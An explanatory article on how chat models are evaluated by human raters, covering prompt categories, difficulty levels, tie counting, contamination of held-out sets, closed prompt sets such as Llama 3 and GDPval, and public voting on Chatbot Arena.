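# Human evaluation of chat models: prompt categories, difficulty levels and held-out test sets

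## What a human evaluation of a chat model measures

In a human evaluation of a chat model, people read the model's answers to a fixed list of requests and judge how good they are, usually by comparing them with another model's answers to the same requests. A chat model is a language model that replies to people in conversation, as ChatGPT does. Each request is called a prompt, the list is the prompt set, and the people who judge the answers are raters. Developers use these evaluations to find out whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, and researchers use them to rank models from different companies.

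The result is usually a single number, such as a 55% win rate for model A against model B. That number could change with different prompts, different raters or a different way of counting cases where a rater had no preference. The test measures only how often these raters, answering this question, preferred one model's replies to these prompts, so any claim that one model is better in general is an inference.

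### Why there is no answer key

A program can check the answers to some requests, such as the product of two numbers, by comparing them with the right answers. Much of what people want from chat models can't be checked this way. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of them. Some of those requests, such as those for dates or capitals, have a right answer, but there is no answer key for making a cover letter warmer or planning a week of cheap dinners.

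The older workaround is to have a person write a good reply in advance, called a reference answer, and have a program score the model by how closely its text resembles that reply. Evaluators of translation and summarisation have long relied on this method. It works badly for open-ended requests because one reference or a handful of them cannot cover the range of possible answers, as *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) points out. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) likewise distrusts reference-based scores because many different outputs may be equally valid. For example, a cover letter that opens with an anecdote can be as good as the reference but have almost no phrases in common with it.

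What a human evaluation measures depends on what the raters are asked. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) asked raters how happy they would be with the reply if they had sent the prompt themselves, and told them to apply whatever criteria they thought important. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) asked which of two replies better preserved a stated set of values. The two sets of scores measure different things, and a rater who does not check facts may be happy with a reply that is wrong. Readers often cannot find out what raters were asked. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers that used human evaluation on long-form text, and only around half gave the raters' guidelines or justified their choice of qualities to measure.

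### One prompt, from choice to count

An evaluation might include the prompt "My landlord is keeping my deposit over a scuffed wall. Write a short, polite email asking for it back." An evaluator writes the prompt or picks it from a collection of real requests, then labels it with a category and a difficulty level. The category is the kind of request, in this case writing. The difficulty level is set by a stated rule. If "medium" means that a good answer must meet two or three separate requirements, this prompt is medium.

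Together the labels place the prompt in a stratum, a group of prompts that the evaluator samples and reports separately. Here the stratum is medium-difficulty writing prompts. Sampling by stratum lets the evaluator set the mix of prompts in advance. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) drew 60 items for human evaluation this way, 42 from language research and 18 from research that combines language with images, so that chance could not skew the sample toward one field.

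Two models then receive the same text, and the evaluator saves both emails and removes the models' names, which can affect people's judgments. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 556 people pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in English translation and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. People chose the GPT-4 passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The passages were identical throughout, so the labels alone caused the gap of 13.7 percentage points between swapped and true labels. Those labels set a human against a machine, and the effect of one company's name against another's could well be smaller, but hiding the names takes almost no effort.

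The evaluator also shuffles the order, so that each model's email appears on the left about half the time. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the second of two answers over the first by 5.1%. The paper suggests that people may lean toward whatever they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied the second answer more often. Whichever explanation is right, shuffling keeps either model from gaining from its position. The size of this preference seems to vary. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation across several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the answers in reverse order, and its raters were over 90% consistent.

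Now the rater reads the prompt and both emails and picks the left one, the right one or a tie. Raters for *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, spent about 180 seconds on each judgement. At that pace, 500 prompts with four judgements each take 100 hours and cost $1,600 at the project's rate of $16 an hour.

When several raters judge the same pair of responses, papers differ in how they combine the ratings. Suppose one rater prefers model A's email and another calls a tie. *ActReview* (2026) gives 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie, then averages across raters, so model A would get 0.75. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) lets the preference override the tie, so model A would get a full win. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* used three raters and took the majority choice, recording a tie when there was no majority,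 such as when A, B and tie got one vote each.

### Comparing and rating

The email test is a pairwise comparison, in which the rater judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In the alternative, an absolute rating, the rater scores each answer separately, say from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Both are common. In the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, 22% used pairwise comparison, 22% an ordered scale of agreement or quality, 21% a numeric scale and 26% a yes-or-no question.

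*HelpSteer2-Preference* collected both ratings and preferences for the same answers. The two agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' ratings and the strength of the preference, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rating scale has only five steps, so two good models will often receive the same score. Comparisons can detect differences that the ratings miss, and when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

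Comparing two answers doesn't measure how good either one is. A model can beat a poor rival every time and still write poor emails. In *PARIKSHA*, raters picked a winner in 53% of the pairs in which they judged both answers to contain made-up content, and each of those verdicts counts the same as any other win.

### Adding up the choices

Suppose the prompt set has 10 prompts, and model A wins on 4, ties on 3 and loses on 3. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, and its value depends on how the evaluator treats ties.

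| What happens to ties | Win rate of model A | Win rate of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the total | 4/7 = 57% | 3/7 = 43% |
| Split, half a win to each model | 5.5/10 = 55% | 4.5/10 = 45% |
| Kept in the total, no credit to either | 4/10 = 40% | 3/10 = 30% |

All of these are in use. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* drops ties and reports their share separately. *ActReview* splits them. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* calculates both a "strict" rate, which counts only outright wins, and a "weighted" rate, which gives partial credit for ties, and found that the choice made little difference to its ranking. Readers can mistake one kind of rate for another. For example, anyone who takes 50% as parity would read model A's 40% as a defeat, even though model A won more often than it lost.

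The net win margin avoids that misreading. It is the share of wins minus the share of losses, with ties left in the total:

net win margin = (wins − losses) / (wins + ties + losses)

Model A's margin is (4 − 3)/10, or +10 percentage points. A margin of zero means that the models are level. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) uses the same formula, under the name Net Gain, for raters who mark each answer as better than, the same as or worse than a baseline. The win rate with split ties is always 50% plus half the margin, which here is 50 + 5 = 55%.

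Dropping ties enlarges the measured difference between two models, and the effect grows with the share of ties. If model A wins once, ties nine times and never loses, its net win margin is +10 points and its win rate is 55% with ties split, but 100% with ties dropped. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) deliberately leaves ties out as a best case for detecting a difference, and reports that other ways of encoding them shrink the measured margins and raise the number of judgements an evaluation needs.

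Some published results have enough ties that how they are counted can change the win rate substantially. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) tested a method for deciding when an AI companion should use what it remembers about a user, with language models as judges. One judge preferred the method in 36.5% of 400 pairs, preferred the baseline in 21.3% and could not distinguish the rest. The paper reports a net margin of +15.3 points. The method's win rate is about 37% if ties count as non-wins, 58% if each counts as half a win and 63% if they are excluded. In *HREF*, by contrast, raters chose a tie only 4.9% of the time, so the treatment of ties could hardly change the win rate. If evaluators report the counts of wins, ties and losses, readers can calculate any of these figures.

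### How a test prompt gets into training

A win on the deposit email means less if the model was already trained on that prompt. Models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous number of documents, many of them from the web. In fine-tuning, which many developers call post-training, developers train it on a far smaller set of requests with good replies, then reward it for answers that people or programs score highly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a model whose training data is public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An intermediate stage used 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and another stage extended the model to long documents before fine-tuning.

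The prompt could enter the training data at any of these points. If it was on a public web page, the pretraining data may contain it. If somebody once typed it into a chatbot, it may be in a collection of conversations, and developers train on such collections. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, took some of their fine-tuning prompts from WildChat, a public set of real user chats. Entry during fine-tuning is probably more serious, because the prompt then tends to come with a good reply. Even a paraphrase or translation of the deposit request, paired with a good email, could train the model in much the same way.

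Contamination is the presence of test prompts, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts training data from the same source as the test, such as the other half of a randomly divided benchmark. Raters cannot detect contamination by reading responses. They are right to prefer a good email, and the error arises only when someone uses the result to predict how the model will perform on prompts it was not trained on. A held-out prompt is one that the evaluator keeps out of the training data and away from the people who train and tune the model, since a developer who knows the test can tune the model for it without training on its prompts.

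### Three views of how to do it

Evaluators broadly agree on hidden names and shuffled order. They disagree about where the prompts should come from and who should judge.

Some evaluators favour a closed prompt set, in which they write or select prompts to a plan, keep them unpublished and give them to chosen raters. Others favour public voting, in which visitors to a site such as Chatbot Arena enter their own prompts and vote between two unnamed models. A third group leaves most of the judging to a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person, and uses people to check it. That approach has spread quickly, and half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read in full used model judges. In *Aegix Pulse*, the model judge was fairly consistent when it scored the same material repeatedly, but its findings did not always point in the same direction as those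 of the human reviewers.

With a closed set, someone has to decide which categories to include, how much weight to give each and what counts as hard, whereas in public voting these depend on what visitors ask. Keeping the prompts secret matters most to an evaluator who wants to reuse them the next year. Checking for overlap with training data requires access to that data, which outsiders seldom have. Raters may be paid and trained, may be the users who asked the questions, or may only audit a machine's judgements. Cost limits how many judgements can be collected. Lee chooses between the designs based on purpose and budget, using open-ended prompts for realism or broad coverage and a curated set for ranking models with few judgements.

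## The case for a closed prompt set written to a plan

Supporters of a closed prompt set want the evaluator to decide what the models are asked. Visitors to a voting site ask whatever they like, so an evaluator who wants to know how well a model handles Hindi, or the tenth message of a long conversation, has to hope that enough people try it. With a planned set, the evaluator writes those prompts. A rare type of request can get as many prompts as a common one, which makes sense if a bad answer to the rare one would do more harm.

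The evaluator also controls the difficulty. Two good models will often both answer an easy question well, so easy prompts tend to end in ties, and the balance of easy and hard prompts can even decide the winner. Suppose model A's net win margin is −10 percentage points on easy prompts, zero on medium ones and +20 on hard ones. In a set with 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard prompts, its overall margin is

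0.1 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = +11 points.

Swapping the shares of easy and hard prompts changes the margin to 0.6 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = −4 points, so model B wins. A voting site also has a mix of easy and hard prompts, but nobody chose that mix, and it can change from month to month.

In each vote on such a site, both models answer the same prompt, but over thousands of votes one model may get more coding questions and another more requests for recipes. Part of the gap between their results may then come from the questions. With a fixed set, the evaluator can keep the questions the same and change one thing at a time.

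In 2023, Meta used a fixed set of prompts to compare its chat model Llama 2 with ChatGPT. The largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Both models had received a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. When Meta reran the comparison without ChatGPT's system prompt, Llama 2's win rate rose to 44%. On prompts with only one user message, it rose from 36% to nearly 49%. If the prompts had also changed, Meta would have had much more trouble telling what caused the increase.

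If the evaluator also holds out the prompts, a model can't score well by training on them, and any gain by next year's model on the same prompts is a sign of progress.

### Four sets from 2023 and 2024

Early designers varied in how much they planned. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues set out to show that 1,000 carefully chosen examples are enough to fine-tune a chat model. To get test prompts from outside those examples, they split into two groups, each of which wrote 250 prompts inspired by their own or their friends' interests. They used Group A's prompts for training and development. After removing some problematic prompts from Group B's set, they combined the remaining 230 with 70 from popular posts on r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, to form the test set. The two groups had been in close contact beforehand, which weakens the separation between training and test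 prompts.

The plan for LIMA's test set had no quotas for topic or difficulty, so the set covers whatever a few researchers and Reddit users found interesting. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models. They judged LIMA's answer better than or equal to GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

Because the authors knew both the training data and the test, they could check how much it helped the model to have trained on similar prompts. Of the 50 test prompts they examined, 43 had a training example in a related format, such as a letter or a piece of advice. They added 13 prompts to the 7 that had none, which made 20 unfamiliar prompts. The model gave excellent answers to 45% of these, compared with 50% of the original sample, and failed on 20%, compared with 12%. Twenty prompts are too few to settle much, but someone who sees only the votes on a public site couldn't make the comparison.

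Meta's set for Llama 2 was larger and more organised, with over 4,000 prompts in five categories: factual questions, writing and content creation, language assistance, recommendations, and dialogue. About half were multi-turn, meaning the model had to answer the last message of a conversation. A model has to write the earlier replies in such a conversation, and that model might then have an advantage. To be fair to both models, Meta had its workers create conversations in four ways: talking to ChatGPT, talking to Llama 2, picking the better of the two replies at every turn, or alternating between the two.

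Even here, Meta did not use the same prompts for every comparison. The comparison with ChatGPT used 4,173 prompts, while the one with MPT, an open model, used 3,210. This was partly because Meta dropped prompts of more than 1,000 tokens for the open models. Meta also warned that the set contained no coding or reasoning prompts and that different prompts could have produced different results.

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta began with a taxonomy, a tree of categories and subcategories meant to cover as many of the model's abilities as possible. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (2025) includes one such tree for a human evaluation. One of its broad areas, writing and content creation, contains categories such as creative writing, which has subcategories such as poetry and songwriting, social media posts, and fictional stories.

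Meta used its taxonomy to collect about 7,000 prompts. The single-turn prompts covered English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. The multi-turn prompts covered English, reasoning and coding, in conversations of 2 to 11 turns. Within each category, Meta spread the prompts evenly over the subcategories. It also sorted them into three difficulty levels, aiming for roughly 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard. The modelling teams had no access to the prompts.

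Meta reported results separately for each ability. The largest Llama 3 model was about level with GPT-4 on most of them, but it did better on multi-turn reasoning and coding and worse in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. A single average would have hidden these differences, which a developer needs to know about when deciding what to fix next.

NVIDIA took a much smaller approach in the same year with its model Nemotron-4 340B. It used 136 prompts in ten categories, which it took mainly from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, and added a category for multi-turn chat. An appendix gives the exact counts:

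| Category | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Classification | 21 |
| Generation | 18 |
| Open questions | 18 |
| Multi-turn chat | 16 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 15 |
| Summarisation | 15 |
| Rewriting | 11 |
| Brainstorming | 10 |
| Extraction | 8 |
| Other | 4 |

With so few prompts, one group of trained raters could judge every response, which keeps standards even. Nemotron-4 won 28.19% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4, tied 46.57% and lost 25.24%, a net win margin of about 3 points. Those percentages are consistent with 408 judgements, or three per prompt. Results for individual categories are less reliable. NVIDIA reported that its model was level with GPT-4 or ahead of it in every category except extraction and rewriting, but the extraction result rests on eight prompts, so a different verdict on one of them would move it by 12.5 points.

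### GDPval and its successors

The prompts in these sets are mostly things that someone might type into a chat window. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of planning to professional work. It is OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each requires a finished piece of work, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks in the published subset would take an experienced professional nearly seven hours on average.

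OpenAI's plan started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it considered only occupations done mostly on a computer and chose those with the highest total wages. GPT-4o labeled the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. OpenAI then hired professionals to write at least 30 tasks per occupation based on their own work.

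These writers had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. At least three people reviewed each task. One of them worked in the same occupation and checked that a colleague could complete the task with the materials provided. Experts also rated difficulty from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.2. OpenAI measured difficulty after the tasks were written, whereas Meta fixed the shares of its three difficulty levels in advance.

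Because the plan starts from an official list, readers can see what the set leaves out. The 220 tasks OpenAI published touch on 26 of the database's 41 types of work activity, but only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks. The set also excludes physical work and anything that depends on talking to other people.

For the main results, professionals from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models with work by a human expert. The work could still reveal which model had produced it, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Raters took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, against about three minutes for a judgement in *HREF*. Each model produced three answers to each of the 220 tasks, and three raters judged each answer, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At 109 minutes and $86 each,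 these would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000, although ranking several pieces of work in one sitting probably reduced the total.

Because OpenAI controlled the wording of GDPval's prompts, it could also test shorter versions that left out details such as where to find the data or how to format the result. These were 42% of the original length, and GPT-5 did worse on them because it struggled to work out the missing context. A busy manager's requests are often closer to the short versions, so scores on the original prompts may well overstate how models would perform on real requests.

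| Set | Prompts | Source | Categories | Difficulty levels | Secrecy | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA (2023) | 300 | 230 from the authors, 70 from Reddit | No quotas | None | Separate authors for training and test prompts | Crowd workers |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Over 4,000 | Collected by hand, some in conversation with models | 5 | None | A few examples published | Three raters per pair |
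| Llama 3 (2024) | About 7,000 | Collected to fit a taxonomy | 9 abilities, with subcategories | 10% easy, 30% medium, 60% hard | No access for modelling teams | Human raters |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 136 | Categories mainly from InstructGPT | 10 | None | Category counts published | One trained group |
| GDPval (2025) | 1,320 | Professionals, from their own work | 44 occupations | Expert ratings from 1 to 5 | 220 tasks published, and the main results rest on these | Professionals in the same occupation |

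In 2025 the best model on GDPval was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work beat or tied the human expert's 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting 84.9% for its own GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Several newer sets keep the planned tasks but use a model as the judge. For *GDP.xlsx* (2026), professionals wrote new requests about spreadsheets, each with a list of yes-or-no criteria, and every task went through three rounds of review. A model judge applies the criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. The writers started with work where leading models had already failed them. This makes the set hard, but it also makes a model's score a poor guide to how much ordinary spreadsheet work it could do.

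*DAYJOB* (2026) tests longer jobs that end in documents such as credit memos and appeal letters, and its model judge can open the files and check the work. It also describes APEX, a set of 400 held-out cases, with 100 each from investment banking, consulting, corporate law and primary care. An expert would need 109 minutes per assessment, so it is easy to see why the designers chose a model judge.

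### When the developer marks its own work

Control over the prompts makes a planned set attractive, but it also gives the designer many ways to tilt the result. The designer is often the company that built the model, as when Meta tested Llama, NVIDIA tested Nemotron and OpenAI tested GPT-5. Even without intending to cheat, a company that has spent months on its model's writing will find it natural to include plenty of writing prompts. The mix of easy and hard prompts matters too, since changing it can change which model wins, as it did with models A and B.

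The developer also decides how to count the ratings. In the Llama 3 evaluation, raters could rate one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, but Meta counted only the last two as wins, and its charts left out ties. Another team could reasonably have counted every preference and reported different win rates from the same judgements.

Outsiders cannot check any of this without seeing the prompts. Meta acknowledged that nobody outside the company could reproduce the results of its internal safety tests for Llama 3, and for that reason it did not name the competing models. The prompts for its human evaluation were also closed, but it named GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in those results.

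Hiding the prompts from the modelling teams does not fully solve the problem either. Meta found that tone, structure and length strongly affected what raters preferred, and said it was optimising for them in fine-tuning. A team can learn what raters like without seeing the test prompts. Training for those preferences might make the model better for users too, but it might just make its answers look better.

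There is some evidence that a developer's own judge can overrate the developer's model. While developing Llama 2, Meta compared it with ChatGPT using its own reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences. When Meta used GPT-4 as the judge instead, Llama 2 still won more than 60% of the time, but its lead shrank.

Developers also choose which results to publish. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* pointed out that, on one internal coding test, OpenAI had compared the model only with its predecessor. Five months later, OpenAI announced its next major model in *GPT-6 Astra*, and the results tables had no GDPval score. They included several internal tests, such as a set of design tasks on which GPT-6 Astra scored 50.0% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 35.8%. OpenAI may have had good reason to drop GDPval, since scores were already above 80%, but readers can't examine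 the design tasks that appeared instead.

None of this proves that developers' evaluations usually favour their own models, and GDPval is a counterexample. OpenAI paid for it, and a competitor's model, Claude, came first. OpenAI even ran Claude through Anthropic's app so that it could use the app's file-creation tools, which probably helped Claude. Still, a company can decide not to publish an unflattering result, and outsiders see only the published ones.

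### What can make a closed set credible

The easiest remedy is to describe the procedure in detail while keeping the prompts secret. NVIDIA's table of counts reveals none of its prompts but still lets readers see that the extraction result is fragile. A full description also lets another team write a second set by the same rules and check whether the models rank in the same order. Meta's account of the Llama 3 set only partly allows this, because it gives the shares of easy, medium and hard prompts but no rule for telling them apart. Another team could therefore label prompts as hard that Meta would label as medium.

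A description also can't show that the prompts match the plan, but published samples help readers check. Meta printed seven example prompts for Llama 2. One asks the model to solve a problem about removing 35% of the jelly beans from a jar and show its reasoning, which seems inconsistent with Meta's statement that the set contained no reasoning prompts.

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) examined a task from GDPval's larger sample. The task asks for a tool to assess the risks of applicants for federal grants, and its public 54-point scoring guide covers formatting, headings, length, topics and citations. Readers can judge from the guide how much of a compliance officer's job the task represents. The paper treats such a task as representing one part of an occupation.

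Published samples are no longer secret, and other people start using them in their own ways. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) used 201 of the 220 public GDPval tasks and reported scores on the criteria instead of wins and ties, so its numbers are not comparable with OpenAI's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaced the professionals with a model judge, which agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons checked.

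Developers can also train models for this kind of work with the public tasks in mind. *WorkFactory* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, an automated version of the test that uses Elo ratings, a scale from chess that turns wins and losses into a single number. WorkPilot-27B, the paper's model for professional tasks, scored 1,612, while Qwen3.6-27B, a general model of the same size, scored 975. Human experts' work scores about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. WorkPilot may be much better at office work in general or only at tasks that resemble the public ones, and the ratings can't show which. A hidden set could help. OpenAI still has 1,100 unpublished tasks, and if a model did far better on the public 220 than on comparable hidden ones, there would be reason to suspect that it was trained with the public tasks in mind.

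The most convincing remedy is for an outside evaluator to hold the prompts and run the test. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles scored by a program rather than by people, and keeps some of the puzzles private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. OpenAI printed only the 99.9% in its table and mentioned the changed settings in a footnote. Both scores are accurate, but readers needed the outside evaluator's report to see how much the result depended on the setup.

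Outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation, especially to test a model before release or see more than ordinary users can. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning, and in return OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of its post. An evaluator that writes its own prompts, pays its own raters and uses the publicly sold version of the model would need no such permission, but it would have to fund the work itself, and its results would arrive only after the launch.

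## The case for public voting on users' own prompts

Public voting spares an outside evaluator most of the cost of prompts and raters, because visitors to a website write the prompts and do the rating. The best-known site, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a student project at UC Berkeley and has been called Arena since January 2026. Visitors choose between two unnamed models and see the names only after voting.

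*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, emphasises the prompts. An open site gathers new and varied ones, and they come from people who are using chat models rather than from a team imagining what users might want. Another strength is that, in the text rankings, the person who wrote the prompt also casts the vote. For example, a tenant trying to get a deposit back knows how well they get on with the landlord and how firm the email should be, whereas a paid rater has to guess.

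The mix of prompts also changes as people's requests change. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of non-English prompts on Arena rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The maintainers of a closed set would have to notice such a change and write new prompts to match.

Public voting also produces a large number of judgements. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026. These votes cover hundreds of models, including image and video generators, so each model gets only a small share. Even so, Arena doesn't list a model with fewer than 1,000 votes, whereas NVIDIA's comparison of Nemotron-4 with GPT-4 apparently rested on about 400 judgements.

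Smaller groups can use the method too. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Sainz, Perez and colleagues opened a voting site to anyone who spoke Basque and collected 12,890 preferences from about 1,680 people in 14 days. Participants judged content and language separately, because some of the models wrote poor Basque. The team offered prizes for activity and had to find and ban people who voted carelessly to win them.

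### From votes to a ranking

A plain win rate would be unfair on such a site, since a model that happens to meet weak opponents wins more often. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. It gives each model a strength, r, and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j depends only on their two strengths:

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

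Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats model C in 60 of 100, and A never meets C. Only the differences between strengths matter, so C's strength can be set to 0. The best fit then gives B a strength of 0.405 and A a strength of 0.811. Since e^0.405 is 1.5 and e^0.811 is 2.25, the formula gives A a 2.25/(2.25 + 1.5) = 60% chance against B, which matches the votes. It also predicts that A would beat C 2.25/(2.25 + 1) = 69% of the time. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%.

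The formula can correct for biases in how people vote. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each effect so that neither counts towards a model's strength. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had already added terms for answer length and formatting.

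The prediction about A and C is reliable only if one kind of strength decides all the votes. If A met B on poems and B met C on code, the votes give little evidence of how A and C compare on either. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order, even among the three that stayed. They also found that Arena had quietly stopped, or almost stopped, showing 205 of its 243 public models, while its official list of retired models had 47 names.

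Uneven numbers of votes can also make rankings less reliable. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared several ranking systems and found that Bradley–Terry could be accurate only when each model had the same number of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, was more consistent. In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to frequent pairings, which makes the ranking fairer to rarely shown models but increases the uncertainty in the scores.

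Near the top of the table, a few votes can decide the order. If one model beats another by 5,005 votes to 4,995, six voters switching sides would reverse the result. For this reason, Arena has published a range of possible ranks beside each position since November 2025. The best rank in a model's range is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning those whose margin of error lies entirely above its own. A model listed third might have a range from first to sixth.

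That range accounts for chance but not for dishonest votes. Hiding the models' names is supposed to prevent those, but software can often infer which model wrote an answer, as Cho and Kim showed in *InterPol* (2026). Arena removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, which should catch crude attempts.

### Sorting the prompts afterwards

Because nobody plans the prompts, Arena sorts them into categories after users submit them. It added a category for hard prompts in May 2024. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that a prompt gets a point for each criterion it meets and counts as hard if it gets six or more. About 20% of a million prompts qualified.

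The category matters because a good overall rank can hide a weakness. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) found that the win rate of Meta's Llama 3 against the strongest models of the time dropped quickly as prompts met more of the seven criteria.

By November 2025, the hard category held about a third of all prompts, and Arena had added a stricter category, Expert, with 5.5% of them. Even a category this narrow can have plenty of data, since 5.5% of a million votes is 55,000. Arena also added eight rankings for occupational fields, such as "law and government" and "medicine and healthcare".

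Because Arena sorts prompts into categories after collecting votes, it can correct a category without collecting new ones. In October 2025, it decided that some prompts in the coding category only looked like code, removed them and recalculated the scores from the old votes. But sorting can't add requests that visitors don't make.

### How new the prompts are

Arena's chief executive said in June 2026 that about 80% of daily queries are new. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* reported the same figure after examining 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. Arena converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared it with earlier prompts. It counted a prompt as a repeat if the similarity was 0.7 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. About 75% of each day's prompts had no such match from a previous day. When Arena ignored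 repeats by the same person on the same day, 80% of prompts were unique.

If 80% of prompts are new, 200 of every 1,000 resemble one that somebody has already sent, and a developer with a collection of old prompts could have trained on good answers to them. Some of these repeats hardly matter, such as greetings like "hi", which make up 2.1% of the data. Others are favourite test questions that a developer can easily prepare for, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". People send these in large numbers when a new model comes out.

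Singh and colleagues used a stricter measure on 197,217 conversations that Arena had sent to models from Cohere, an AI company where several of them work. They found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% if very close matches are included. That is well below a fifth, but still enough to help a developer in a close contest.

Arena has since reduced the effect of popular questions. In July 2025, it began limiting how many copies of the most frequent prompts it keeps, which removes around 10% of votes. The filter seems to match identical text, so a reworded strawberry question would probably not be removed.

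### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its entry on Arena was an experimental version, not the one people could download. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version to its tests.

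Later that month, Singh and colleagues published their study, which combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To look for unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers could see the scores of these versions, choose one to release and leave the other scores unpublished.

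Choosing the best of many scores is a problem because each score is partly luck. If 27 versions are equally good, their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest will overstate how good that version is. The team tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

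Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error, but a developer who can choose between two scores will pick the higher one, even if it is higher only by chance. The size of this advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave two different estimates, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, objects that the size of the simulated gain came from a spread of scores that Singh's team had picked arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate was around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would turn an even contest into a win rate of just under 52%. Arena expects even that gain to disappear as new votes come in.

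However, Arena simulated identical versions, so its estimate covers only the gain from luck. When the versions differ, the developer also learns which one voters like best, and new votes do not remove the gain from choosing it. Arena considers this a benefit because a good test should help developers find their best model, but developers can only use this test to find the model that Arena's voters like best.

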